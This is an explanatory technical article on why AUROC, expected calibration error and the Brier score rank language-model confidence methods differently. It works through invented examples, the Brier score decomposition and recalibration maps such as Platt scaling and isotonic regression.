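# Why discrimination metrics and calibration error rank language model confidence methods differently

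## What a confidence score is and the two ways to judge it

Large language models write wrong answers in much the same fluent prose as right ones. A confidence score helps tell them apart. It is a number assigned to an answer, and a higher number is supposed to mean the answer is more likely to be correct. Software can use the score to decide which answers to withhold or pass to a person, and readers can use it to decide which to check. The score doesn't have to be a probability, as long as a higher number means more confidence.

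A confidence method is a procedure that produces such scores. Researchers compare these methods on discrimination, which is whether right answers get higher scores than wrong ones, and on calibration, which is whether the scores match how often the answers are right. If a method is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers it scores at 0.8 are right. A method can have either property without the other.

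### The data behind every metric

All the metrics start from the same table. Each row holds a question, the model's answer, a label (1 if the answer is correct, 0 if it is wrong) and the confidence score. The metrics use only the score and the label. The share of rows with label 1 is the model's accuracy, or base accuracy.

The labels depend on a chosen rule for what counts as correct. String comparison marks "the FBI" as wrong when the reference answer is "Federal Bureau of Investigation". Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, avoid this by having another language model judge whether the answer and the reference match. Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, a survey of the field, criticize papers for often leaving their rule implicit, which leads readers to compare results obtained under different rules.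 Any labelling error affects every metric below.

The score and the label also have to refer to the same answer. This is easy to get wrong when the dataset supplies a reference answer, because the software can score that answer as readily as the model's own. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, deliberately scored the reference answer instead. Under the prompt that had produced the model's own answers, this lowered one kind of confidence by 0.458 on average.

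### Where the scores come from

The simplest way to get a confidence score is to ask the model to state one as a percentage. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, trained GPT-3 to follow each arithmetic answer with a line such as "Confidence: 61%". Newer models can do this from a prompt alone, typically one that requests a best guess and the probability that it is correct. The method works with any model that writes text, even if the user can't see its internal probabilities. However, the stated percentages tend to cluster around a few values. When Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, collected stated confidence from a Qwen reasoning model, nearly all of the scores were at the extremes of the scale.

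**Token probability.** A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each one a probability given the text so far. Multiplying these gives the probability of the whole answer, but the product shrinks as answers get longer, so researchers often take the geometric mean instead. An answer of two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4 gets √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6. Lin and colleagues point out that this kind of score applies to a particular wording, so if a claim can be phrased in many ways, each phrasing may have a low probability even when the model is sure of the claim.

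The score also depends on the text before the answer. Kim and Kang held each answer and its label fixed and changed only the preceding text, across five models and four datasets. Replacing a bare question with the prompt that had produced the answer raised the average token score from 0.149 to 0.732. It also changed how the answers ranked, so that a score that had barely separated right answers from wrong ones now separated them better than stated confidence did. Token probability is therefore a single confidence method only when the prompt is specified.

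In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) had models evaluate their own answers using **P(True)**. The model first answers the question. A second prompt then shows it the question and the proposed answer, with the options "(A) True" and "(B) False", and the score is the probability the model assigns to "True". Matta and colleagues divide this by the total probability of the two options, so 0.6 on "True" and 0.2 on "False" gives 0.75. The distribution of scores seems to vary a lot between set-ups. Kadavath and colleagues found typical scores close to 0.5 when the prompt contained no worked examples, whereas Matta and colleagues found P(True) bunched at the extremes, like stated confidence.

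**Agreement between samples** measures how often a model gives the same answer when asked the same question repeatedly. Answers can differ between runs because language models can choose their tokens partly at random. If 12 runs out of 16 give the same answer, that answer gets a score of 0.75. For free-form text, something has to decide which answers mean the same thing, and Matta and colleagues use a language model for this too. The method assumes that a model's answers vary more when it is wrong, so a mistake repeated on every run gets a perfect score. Agreement also takes a lot of compute, since each sample is a full run of the model. With few samples the scores are coarse. With two, for example, the most common answer can only score 0.5 or 1.

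These four are the common methods, but there are others. Sarfati and colleagues, for instance, train small classifiers to predict correctness from the model's internal activations.

### Two different properties

The usual definition of calibration comes from work on image and text classifiers. A confidence score is calibrated if, for every value *p* that occurs, a share *p* of the answers with that confidence is correct. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of 100 predictions with confidence 0.8 each, of which 80 should be correct. Calibration is a property of groups of answers, and it depends on which questions are in the test. Matta and colleagues note that a score with perfect calibration on a benchmark must be miscalibrated on the subset of questions that the model got wrong, where accuracy is zero.

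Discrimination concerns order only. It is perfect when every correct answer has a higher score than every wrong one, whatever the numbers are.

A confidence score can be well calibrated but discriminate poorly, or the reverse. If a model is right 60% of the time and gives every answer a confidence of 0.6, its calibration is perfect, but the score can't separate right answers from wrong ones. If the model instead gives 0.02 to every right answer and 0.01 to every wrong one, a threshold between the two values removes all the errors, but the score is poorly calibrated because answers given a confidence of 0.02 are always right.

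Lin and colleagues included a constant score as a baseline, setting it to the value that worked best on their training questions. On one of their two test sets, it had a calibration error of 8.5 percentage points, compared with 19.0 for the percentages they had trained GPT-3 to state. Kadavath and colleagues found that adding worked examples to the P(True) prompt mainly improved calibration and did less to help separate right from wrong answers.

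Papers use the word "calibration" in different senses, so the name of the metric is a safer guide to what was measured than the word in the abstract. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) uses "calibration" for how well confidence rank-orders outcomes, which most other papers call discrimination. That paper states its usage, but Liang and colleagues find that authors often report ranking results as calibration.

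### ECE, AUROC and the Brier score

Ten invented answers illustrate all three metrics. Five have confidence 0.95, and four of those are correct. The other five have confidence 0.65, and two of those are correct. Base accuracy is 0.6.

**Expected calibration error (ECE)** estimates how far the scores are from calibration. Exact scores seldom repeat often enough to compare each one with an accuracy, so the calculation groups them. The standard version cuts the range from 0 to 1 into ten bins of equal width, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps with larger bins counting for more:

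$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{10} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(b) - \text{conf}(b)\bigr|$$

Here *N* is the number of answers, *n_b* the number in bin *b*, acc(*b*) their accuracy and conf(*b*) their average confidence. Lower is better.

*Illustration:* the gaps are |0.8 − 0.95| = 0.15 and |0.4 − 0.65| = 0.25, each with weight one half, so ECE = 0.20.

Not every paper that reports "ECE" computes it this way. Kadavath and colleagues use ten bins with equal numbers of answers in each, and *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) uses a smoothing procedure instead of bins. The choice made little difference in Kim and Kang's comparison of stated and token confidence, where the gap between the two averaged about 0.3 and switching estimators changed it by only 0.005 to 0.027. But it could change which method ranks higher when two methods have nearly equal ECE.

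**AUROC** (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures discrimination. In spite of the name, nobody needs to draw a curve to understand it. Take every possible pair of one correct and one wrong answer, and count how often the correct one has the higher score, with a tie counting as half:

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{n_1 n_0}\sum_{i\ \text{correct}}\;\sum_{j\ \text{wrong}}\Bigl[\mathbf{1}(c_i > c_j) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}(c_i = c_j)\Bigr]$$

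There are *n*₁ correct and *n*₀ wrong answers, *c* is the confidence score, and **1**(·) equals 1 when the condition in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Sarfati and colleagues describe AUROC as a bet in which you draw one correct and one wrong answer at random and bet that the correct one has the higher confidence. AUROC is how often you win. An AUROC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is the same as a coin flip.

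For example, six correct and four wrong answers make 24 pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. If the correct answer has the higher confidence score in 12 pairs, the same score in 10 and the lower score in 2, then AUROC = (12 + 5)/24 ≈ 0.71, because each tie counts as half.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Subtracting 0.2 from all ten scores leaves AUROC at 0.71 but lowers ECE from 0.20 to 0.05.

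**The Brier score** is the mean squared difference between the confidence *c* and the label *y*:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i - y_i)^2$$

For example, a correct answer with a confidence of 0.95 has a squared error of 0.05² = 0.0025, and a wrong one has a squared error of 0.95² = 0.9025. The average over all ten answers is 0.2425.

A lower Brier score is also better. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a method gets its best expected score by reporting the true probability of being correct. It combines calibration and discrimination, which makes it a useful summary but makes it hard to tell which of the two is responsible for a poor score. Replacing the ten scores with a constant 0.6 gives a Brier score of 0.24, almost the same as before, even though ECE improves from 0.20 to zero and AUROC drops from 0.71 to chance.

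### Which property matters more

More than half of the papers in Liang and colleagues' survey that test confidence scores against correctness (81 of 146) report only ranking metrics, such as AUROC and the area under the risk-coverage curve.

In *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026) argue for using AUROC to compare stated percentages with agreement between samples. They test three reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering, on 17 tasks. They do not trust either scale, because stated percentages are often too high or too low across the board and the values that agreement can take depend on the number of samples. Either signal might still rank correct answers above wrong ones, but ECE or the Brier score would penalise it for its scale.

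That is a reasonable way to compare signals. It is slightly less suited to the study's best method, an equal-weight average of the two scores, because an average depends on the scale of its parts. In this case the scale hardly mattered, since AUROC stayed nearly the same over a wide range of weights.

In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) object to AUROC because of the same invariance that Del and colleagues want. A model can inflate all its confidence scores by the same amount without changing its AUROC, but anyone who takes those scores at face value will be overconfident. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider ranking alone "less useful for deployment", where people and automated agents act on the confidence they see. They also found no calibration results in the public reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5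 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Their position paper reports no new experiments, and one of its main examples supports discrimination at least as well as calibration. In the example, two models are each right 90% of the time, and the one that flags its errors is more useful. But flagging errors requires discrimination, because a constant confidence of 0.9 would be perfectly calibrated for both models and flag nothing. Calibration lets a reader treat the score as a probability, which matters a great deal in some uses and not at all in others.

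Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, give discrimination priority over calibration but recommend against using AUROC as a summary. They simulate a model that is wrong 25% of the time and has a well-calibrated confidence score with an AUROC of 0.71, at the low end of the 0.70 to 0.85 range they find typical for factual questions. Withholding enough low-confidence answers to reduce the error rate to 5% also discards 52% of the correct answers. Neither ECE nor AUROC shows the size of this loss, so they ask researchers to plot the full trade-off between errors and lost answers.

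## Why AUROC and ECE can put the same methods in opposite order

Suppose a model answers 20 questions and gets 12 right, so its accuracy is 0.6. Three invented confidence methods score the same 20 answers:

| | 12 correct answers | 8 wrong answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Method A | all at 0.6 | all at 0.6 |
| Method B | all at 0.99 | all at 0.95 |
| Method C | nine at 0.9, three at 0.3 | one at 0.9, seven at 0.3 |

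Method A is the constant score from the previous section, which is calibrated but doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones. Method B separates them perfectly, but it gives 0.95 to answers that are always wrong. Method C gives ten answers a score of 0.9 and another ten a score of 0.3. Nine of the first ten and three of the second ten are correct, so its scores match each group's accuracy but separate right answers from wrong ones imperfectly.

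### Computing the three metrics

**ECE.** All of Method A's answers fall in one bin, where both the average confidence and the accuracy are 0.6, so its ECE is 0. Method C fills two bins with no gap in either, so its ECE is 0 too. Both of Method B's values fall in the top bin. The average confidence there is (12 × 0.99 + 8 × 0.95)/20 = 0.974 and the accuracy is 0.6, which makes the ECE 0.374. (With a separate bin for each value, it would be 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.386.)

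To compute AUROC, we compare 12 × 8 = 96 pairs of one correct and one wrong answer, counting each tie as half. Under Method A every pair is a tie, so AUROC is 0.5. Under Method B the correct answer has the higher score in every pair, so AUROC is 1. Under Method C the correct answer is higher in 9 × 7 = 63 pairs, tied in 9 × 1 + 3 × 7 = 30 and lower in 3 × 1 = 3, so AUROC is (63 + 15)/96 = 0.8125.

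**Brier score.** The squared errors average out as follows:

- Method A: (12 × 0.4² + 8 × 0.6²)/20 = 0.24
- Method B: (12 × 0.01² + 8 × 0.95²)/20 = 0.361
- Method C: (9 × 0.1² + 1 × 0.9² + 3 × 0.7² + 7 × 0.3²)/20 = 0.15

| | ECE (lower is better) | AUROC (higher is better) | Brier score (lower is better) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Method A | 0 | 0.5 | 0.24 |
| Method B | 0.374 | 1 | 0.361 |
| Method C | 0 | 0.8125 | 0.15 |
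| Order | A and C tie, then B | B, C, A | C, A, B |

Each metric ranks the methods differently, and ECE and AUROC put A and B in opposite order. A has the best possible ECE but an AUROC no better than chance, while B has the best possible AUROC but by far the worst ECE.

### Why a constant score can have an ECE of zero

ECE compares only the average confidence and the accuracy of each bin, so distinguishing between answers in the same bin, or spreading scores over more bins, does not in itself improve a method's ECE. Method A needs only the model's overall accuracy to get an ECE of zero, and anyone with a set of labelled questions can estimate that.

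Statisticians noticed this problem earlier in weather forecasting. In *On Comparing Probability Forecasters*, DeGroot and Fienberg (1983) describe a forecaster who gives the long-run frequency of rain as every day's forecast as "well-calibrated but clearly useless as a forecaster". Foster and Hart (2022) argue that calibration does not test expertise, because a forecaster can always make the calibration error as small as they like, and recommend the Brier score instead. For language models, Srey, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, point out the same degenerate case, an ECE of zero with an AUROC of 0.5, and report both metrics.

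Something similar happened in a small benchmark that asked six OpenAI and Anthropic models how many species there are in various groups of birds. GPT-4o had the best ECE because its confidence and accuracy both hardly varied between questions and happened to be about equal. But Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 had the smallest average errors in their estimates, so a reader choosing by ECE alone would have picked the wrong model.

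A score that has shrunk towards the middle can get a low ECE in the same way as a constant score, but it is harder to spot in a histogram. In *Truth in Contrast*, Srey, Lucas and colleagues (2026) tested ways of scoring how likely a statement is to be true, using true and false statements in eight languages. Their own method compares the probability a model assigns to a statement after a prompt about factual statements with the probability after a prompt about non-factual ones. The method looked best calibrated in the languages where it was worst at telling true statements from false ones. In English it had an ECE of 0.158 and an AUROC of 0.778. In Hindi the ECE was much better, at 0.060, but the AUROC fell to 0.581, and Thai was similar.

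Srey and colleagues suspect that the low ECE there partly reflects compressed scores, and the Brier scores support this. They were 0.248 in Hindi and 0.246 in Thai, and a constant score of 0.5 would have got 0.25. Because half the statements were true, that constant score would also have had an ECE of zero.

In the same study, ECE and AUROC ranked two common methods in opposite order. Averaged over the eight languages, the probability of the statement's text had a better ECE than P(True) (0.129 against 0.206) but a worse AUROC (0.567 against 0.694). P(True) was divided by the total probability of the two options. Neither method did well, with Brier scores of 0.264 and 0.269, both worse than the constant's.

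### Why badly scaled scores can have a perfect AUROC

AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence scores, so Method B would still have an AUROC of 1 if it used 0.51 and 0.50 in place of 0.99 and 0.95, but its ECE would fall from 0.374 to 0.094. Similarly, a chart in *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* shows four medical prediction models that all have an AUROC of 0.75, although one is well calibrated, one overestimates the risk, and two underestimate it.

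Real scores can be almost as badly scaled as Method B's. *Language Model Uncertainty Quantification with Attention Chain* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2025) compared confidence methods on nine models that reason in writing before they answer. On MATH, a set of advanced mathematics problems, the probability of the entire response, including the reasoning, had an AUROC of 0.790, about the same as agreement between five samples (0.795). The ECE was 0.500 for response probability and 0.158 for agreement.

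The product of hundreds of token probabilities is close to zero whether or not the answer is right. Li and colleagues selected the answers so that half were correct, so scoring every answer near zero gives an ECE of about 0.5.

The AUROC was good partly because the score was measuring response length. Wrong answers to these problems tended to come with longer reasoning, and a longer response has a lower probability. On a third dataset, where correct and wrong responses were closer in length, the AUROC was only 0.636. An AUROC can therefore be high for a reason that won't carry over to other questions, which is a separate problem from scale.

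Li and colleagues also measured the correlation between ECE and AUROC for their own method. Across nine models, it averaged −0.147. Lower ECE and higher AUROC are better, so the correlation would be strongly negative if models with better discrimination were usually better calibrated too. Nine models are too few to estimate a correlation precisely, but there is no sign here that one metric could replace the other. When Li and colleagues varied the method's settings instead of the model, the correlation was 0.489, so the settings that ranked answers better tended to have worse ECE.

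### Splitting the Brier score

Method C has the best Brier score because it does reasonably well on both discrimination and calibration. The reason A beats B is less obvious, but it follows from a decomposition of the Brier score that the meteorologist A. H. Murphy published in 1973, which takes only a few lines of algebra.

Group the answers by score. Let group *k* contain a share *w_k* of all the answers, let *c_k* be their common score, and let *a_k* be their accuracy. Each correct answer in the group has a squared error of (1 − *c_k*)² and each wrong one has *c_k*², so the average for the group is

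$$a_k(1-c_k)^2 + (1-a_k)\,c_k^2 = (c_k-a_k)^2 + a_k(1-a_k)$$

The first term on the right is the squared gap between confidence and accuracy. The second is the error that would remain if the group's score were exactly right. It is zero if the answers in the group are all correct or all wrong, and largest if they are half and half. Averaging over the groups gives

$$\text{Brier} = \sum_k w_k(c_k-a_k)^2 + \sum_k w_k\,a_k(1-a_k)$$

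Foster and Hart call the two sums the calibration score and the refinement score. Murphy's version goes one step further and compares each group with the overall accuracy *ā*. The average of *a_k*² equals *ā*² plus the variance of *a_k*, so the second sum becomes

$$\sum_k w_k\,a_k(1-a_k) = \bar a(1-\bar a) - \sum_k w_k(a_k-\bar a)^2$$

and the whole score is

$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\sum_k w_k(c_k-a_k)^2}_{\text{calibration error}} - \underbrace{\sum_k w_k(a_k-\bar a)^2}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{\bar a(1-\bar a)}_{\text{base-rate uncertainty}}$$

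Resolution measures how much each group's accuracy differs from the overall accuracy, and higher is better. Base-rate uncertainty depends only on the model's answers, so it is the same for every confidence method that scores them. In the example, it is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24.

| | Calibration error | Resolution | Base-rate uncertainty | Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Method A | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
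| Method B | 0.361 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.361 |
| Method C | 0 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.15 |

Method A has one group, whose accuracy equals the overall accuracy, so its resolution is zero. Method B's groups have accuracies of 1 and 0, so its resolution is 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24, the highest possible on these answers. Its calibration error is 0.6 × 0.01² + 0.4 × 0.95² = 0.361, almost all from the wrong answers. Method C's groups each have an accuracy 0.3 away from the overall accuracy, so its resolution is 0.3² = 0.09.

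A beats B because B's calibration error (0.361) is larger than its advantage in resolution (0.24). This ranking is fair for the scores as they stand, but it is a poor guide to how useful they could become, because B's only fault is its scale, which rescaling can correct.

B also contains the most information in the sense defined by DeGroot and Fienberg, who call one forecaster sufficient for another if the first one's forecasts, plus some random numbers, are enough to imitate the second. B is sufficient for C because we can change each 0.99 score in B to 0.9 with probability 3/4 and to 0.3 otherwise, and each 0.95 score to 0.9 with probability 1/8 and to 0.3 otherwise. On average, this puts nine correct answers and one wrong one at 0.9, as in C. Nobody could turn C's scores into B's without looking at the labels. C is sufficient for A because replacing all of C's scores with 0.6 gives A.

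Ranking the methods by information therefore gives B, C, A, the same order as AUROC. But for many pairs of methods, neither is sufficient for the other. DeGroot and Fienberg use proper scoring rules to rank such pairs. They prove that every proper scoring rule, like the Brier score, splits into a calibration part and a refinement part.

Resolution gave the same order as AUROC here, but the two measures aren't interchangeable. If Method B's two values were swapped, with 0.95 for correct answers and 0.99 for wrong ones, AUROC would be 0. Resolution would still be 0.24, because it depends on how much the groups differ in accuracy, not on which group has the higher score.

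#### When scores don't repeat

The split is harder to compute on real data, where most scores occur only once. Each answer then forms its own group with an accuracy of 0 or 1, so every method gets the maximum resolution, even one that assigns scores at random. Bins are the usual solution, but they can hide real differences. Ten equal-width bins put both of Method B's values in one group, and its resolution drops from 0.24 to zero. The three terms also no longer add up to the Brier score of 0.361, because 0.374² − 0 + 0.24 = 0.380.

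Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* removes the mismatch by defining the terms as differences between Brier scores. Calibration error is the original score minus the score after recalibration, which replaces each confidence value with an estimate of the accuracy at that value. Resolution is the score of a constant forecast minus the recalibrated score. These terms always add up, but accuracy still has to be estimated in some way. If it were estimated with the same ten bins, Method B would have a calibration error of 0.121 and a resolution of zero.

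A smooth curve, such as one fitted by logistic regression, is an alternative to bins. Siegert tried both on the same 27 years of forecasts of whether the European summer would be warmer than the one before. Switching from five bins to logistic regression lowered the calibration error from 0.022 to 0.010 and the resolution from 0.125 to 0.113. A paper that reports these components should therefore also state how it estimated them.

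### What calibration implies about AUROC

Discrimination and calibration are related, because the AUROC of a calibrated score can be calculated from its values alone. *Interpretation of the Area Under the ROC Curve for Risk Prediction Models* (Stern, 2021) derives this for medical risk scores. If exactly 90% of the answers scored 0.9 are correct, and likewise for every other value, we can use the list of scores to work out how many answers at each value are correct and how many are wrong, and those counts are enough to calculate AUROC.

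A formula for it comes from drawing two answers at random, with scores *c* and *d*, where *c* is the higher. Because the scores are calibrated, the chance that the first answer is correct and the second wrong is *c*(1 − *d*). The chance of the reverse is *d*(1 − *c*). The difference between these is *c* − *d*, so the correct order is more common than the incorrect one by exactly the distance between the scores. Let *D* be the average distance between two scores drawn at random. The share of draws with one correct and one wrong answer is 2*ā*(1 − *ā*), which gives

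$$\text{AUROC} = \frac12 + \frac{D}{4\,\bar a(1-\bar a)}$$

For Method C, two random scores differ half of the time, and by 0.6 when they do, so *D* = 0.3. The formula gives an AUROC of 0.5 + 0.3/0.96 = 0.8125, the same as counting pairs. For Method A, *D* is zero, so AUROC is 0.5. Dividing the average distance *D* by twice the mean gives the Gini index, which economists use to measure inequality. *Measures of predictive accuracy, miscalibration and discrimination* (2026) recommends that index as a possible measure of discrimination for calibrated predictions.

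The Brier score also simplifies for calibrated scores. Resolution then equals the variance of the scores, so the Brier score is *ā*(1 − *ā*) minus that variance, as *Alternatives to the ROC Curve AUC and C-statistic for Risk Prediction Models* (Stern, 2023) shows. Method C's scores have a standard deviation of 0.3, so its Brier score is 0.24 − 0.09 = 0.15. Among calibrated methods that score the same answers, AUROC and the Brier score both improve as the scores spread out. They measure spread slightly differently, so they can still disagree, but a reversal like the one between A and B is not possible.

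A calibrated score can reach an AUROC of 1 only if all its values are 0 or 1. Any value in between, such as 0.9, must belong to some correct answers and some wrong ones, and the score can't rank those correct answers above those wrong ones. This limits the AUROC of a calibrated method when the available information doesn't settle whether an answer is right. *Use and misuse of the receiver operating characteristic curve in risk prediction* describes the same limit in medicine, where even perfectly calibrated models of complex diseases can only reach values well below 1. A moderate AUROC is therefore not evidence of poor calibration. If a method has an AUROC of 1 and gives scores like 0.95 and 0.99, it must be miscalibrated.

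The spread of scores needed to reach a given AUROC depends on the base accuracy. Stern compares two calibrated scores, each spread evenly over a range of width 0.02. AUROC is 0.668 when the range is 0 to 0.02 and 0.507 when it is 0.49 to 0.51. Near the ends of the scale, a small difference in score is large in relative terms. For example, an answer scored 0.02 is twice as likely to be correct as one scored 0.01.

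These relations can be used to check published results. If a histogram shows most scores between 0.6 and 0.7 and the AUROC is high, the method can't be calibrated, even if the paper reports a low ECE. For example, suppose a model is right 65% of the time and a method gives 0.66 to every correct answer and 0.63 to every wrong one. The AUROC is 1. Both scores fall in the same bin, where the average confidence is 0.6495, so the ECE is only 0.0005 even though none of the answers scored 0.63 are correct.

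## What recalibration changes, and what published comparisons show

A badly scaled score, like Method B's, gets a poor ECE even when it ranks answers well. Recalibration corrects the scale by replacing each score with a value closer to the accuracy observed at that score, usually without changing the order of the answers. So when ECE and AUROC rank two methods differently, the first thing to check is whether they still do after both methods are recalibrated.

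### Fitting and testing a map

Recalibration needs a set of answers already marked right or wrong.

1. Split the labelled answers at random into two parts. If several answers belong to the same question, keep them together.
2. Use the first part to fit a map from old scores to new ones.
3. On the second part, compute ECE with the old scores and again with the new ones.
4. Compute AUROC both times too, to see whether the map changed the order.

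Setting aside half the answers for testing matters because a flexible recalibration map can overfit the answers used to fit it. If there are too few answers to do this, cross-fitting is an alternative. It divides the answers into, say, five groups and recalibrates each group with a map fitted on the other four.

The labelled answers should also come from the same set-up as the answers the map will be used on. Kim and Kang fitted one map to token probabilities measured after a bare question and another to those measured after the prompt that had produced the answers, then swapped the maps. In all 20 combinations of model and dataset, the swapped map gave a worse Brier score than the map fitted in the matching context. The average difference was between 0.049 and 0.149, depending on the direction of the swap and the type of map. That is large, since the Brier scores with the matching isotonic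 maps were only 0.196 and 0.170.

### Three common maps

**Temperature scaling**, which Guo and colleagues proposed for neural network classifiers, works on logits, the raw numbers that a model converts into probabilities. It divides every logit *z* by the same positive number *T*, the temperature:

$$p_j = \frac{\exp(z_j/T)}{\sum_k \exp(z_k/T)}$$

A temperature above 1 moves the probabilities closer together, which lowers the highest one. A temperature below 1 does the opposite. Fitting *T* means choosing the value that maximises the overall probability of the correct options in the labelled data.

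Temperature scaling fits only one number, so a small set of labelled answers is enough, but it cannot correct some errors. With two options, as in P(True), a score of 0.5 stays at 0.5 whatever the temperature. If a method gives 0.9 to answers that are right 30% of the time, temperature scaling can lower that score only to just above 0.5.

**Platt scaling** fits an S-shaped curve with two parameters:

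$$c' = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-(a s + b))}$$

Here *s* is the old score and *c'* is the new one. The slope *a* stretches or compresses the scale and *b* shifts it up or down, so Platt scaling can lower scores that are too high across the whole range. The old score doesn't have to be a probability.

**Isotonic regression** assumes no particular curve. It finds the map with the smallest squared error among all those that never go down as the score goes up. To do this, it starts with the accuracy at each score. Wherever a higher score has a lower accuracy than the one before it, it merges the two and gives both their combined accuracy, and it repeats this until no such pair is left. For example, with 40 invented answers:

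| Old score | Answers | Correct | Accuracy | New score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 10 | 3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 0.7 | 10 | 6 | 0.6 | 0.55 |
| 0.8 | 10 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.55 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The answers at 0.8 were less accurate than those at 0.7, so isotonic regression gives both groups their combined accuracy, 11/20 = 0.55, as a new score. On these 40 answers, ECE falls from 0.175 to zero. Isotonic regression always has an ECE of zero on the answers used to fit it, because it sets each new score to the accuracy of its group. Only the ECE on other answers is therefore informative.

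### When the order of the answers changes

Platt scaling keeps answers in the same order of confidence as long as the slope *a* is positive, so AUROC and AURC stay exactly the same. AURC, the area under the risk-coverage curve, is the error rate among the answers a system keeps, averaged over every possible cut-off for withholding the least confident ones, so lower is better. A negative slope would reverse the order, but the slope is negative only if higher scores went with lower accuracy in the labelled data.

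Isotonic regression never puts a lower-scoring answer above a higher-scoring one, but it creates ties, which affect AUROC. In the table, merging the two middle groups raises AUROC from 0.677 to 0.689 because their original order was wrong on these answers. If the group at 0.8 did better on the test answers, with six right against five, the same merge would lower AUROC from 0.702 to 0.689. When labelled answers are scarce, many merges reflect only noise.

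Temperature scaling is the least obvious case. Within one question it never changes which option has the highest probability, so the model's answers and its accuracy stay the same. But with more than two options it can change which of two *questions* has the higher confidence:

| | Probabilities of the four options | Confidence at *T* = 1 | Confidence at *T* = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Question 1 | 0.64, 0.12, 0.12, 0.12 | 0.64 | 0.43 |
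| Question 2 | 0.60, 0.38, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.60 | 0.49 |

A temperature of 2 is equivalent to taking the square root of every probability and rescaling the results to add up to 1. This raises small probabilities relative to large ones. In question 1, three options at 0.12 all gain relative to the top option, while in question 2 only one other option has a substantial probability. Temperature can't change how two-option questions rank by confidence, because their confidence depends only on the difference between the two logits.

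Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, cite earlier studies where this reordering slightly improved AUROC, but argue that the effect is inherently small. They count isotonic regression among the maps that preserve order, which is true except where it creates ties. They do warn about ties in histogram binning, a cruder method that gives every score in a bin the same new value, so that a system has to choose at random between answers in the same bin.

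The order can also change when a study fits several maps. If each dataset gets its own map, the order stays the same within each dataset but not across datasets, so an AUROC computed on the pooled answers may change. Cross-fitting causes a milder version of this problem because it uses a slightly different map for each group of answers. Some uses of confidence also depend on the size of the scores, not just their order. Confidence-weighted voting, for example, adds up scores, so even a map that preserves order can change which answer wins.

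### Scores with no fixed scale

Some methods produce numbers that aren't meant as probabilities. Semantic entropy, for example, measures how widely a model's possible answers are spread over different meanings, and it has no upper limit. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty in Language Models*, computed several such measures for GPT-3.5-turbo on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. Semantic entropy sometimes exceeded 100, while two other measures could never exceed 1. ECE compares scores with accuracy, so it can't be applied to such numbers directly.

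A tempting workaround is min-max normalization, which squeezes the entropies *H* into the range from 0 to 1 using the smallest and largest values in the test set:

$$c = 1 - \frac{H - H_{\min}}{H_{\max} - H_{\min}}$$

The result looks like a confidence score, but its ECE depends heavily on the lowest and highest entropies. Suppose five answers have an entropy of 0 and four of them are correct, four have an entropy of 1 and two of them are correct, and one wrong answer has an entropy of 2. The normalized scores are 1, 0.5 and 0, and the ECE is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. If the last answer had an entropy of 4 instead, its score would still be 0, but the scores of the four middle answers would rise from 0.5 to 0.75. The ECE would double to 0.20, while AUROC would stay the same.

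An ECE computed this way therefore depends more on the squeezing than on the method. It's better to fit Platt scaling or isotonic regression to the raw entropies and report the ECE on held-out answers. That ECE describes the entropy and the fitted map together, which is what a user would see.

#### Rank-calibration

Huang and colleagues propose a measure that needs no scale at all. Their starting point is that answers with higher uncertainty should be less correct on average. Let *U* be the uncertainty and let reg(*u*) be the average correctness of answers whose uncertainty is *u*. If reg(*u*) always falls as *u* rises, then for every *u*

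$$P(U \le u) = P(\text{reg}(U) \ge \text{reg}(u))$$

In a perfectly rank-calibrated method, an answer at the edge of the least uncertain 10% is also at the edge of the 10% with the highest expected correctness. The rank-calibration error is the average gap between these two percentile ranks. Because it uses only the ranks of the uncertainty values, rescaling them without changing their order doesn't affect the error.

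Rank-calibration also works with partial correctness. Some studies grade free-form answers by their word overlap with a reference answer, and AUROC then needs a cut-off above which an answer counts as correct. Huang and colleagues show that the choice of cut-off can change which method looks best. In their TriviaQA test, the probability of the response looked worse than the other measures when the cut-off was below 0.2 and better than all of them when it was above 0.8. Rank-calibration needs no cut-off because it uses the overlap grade directly.

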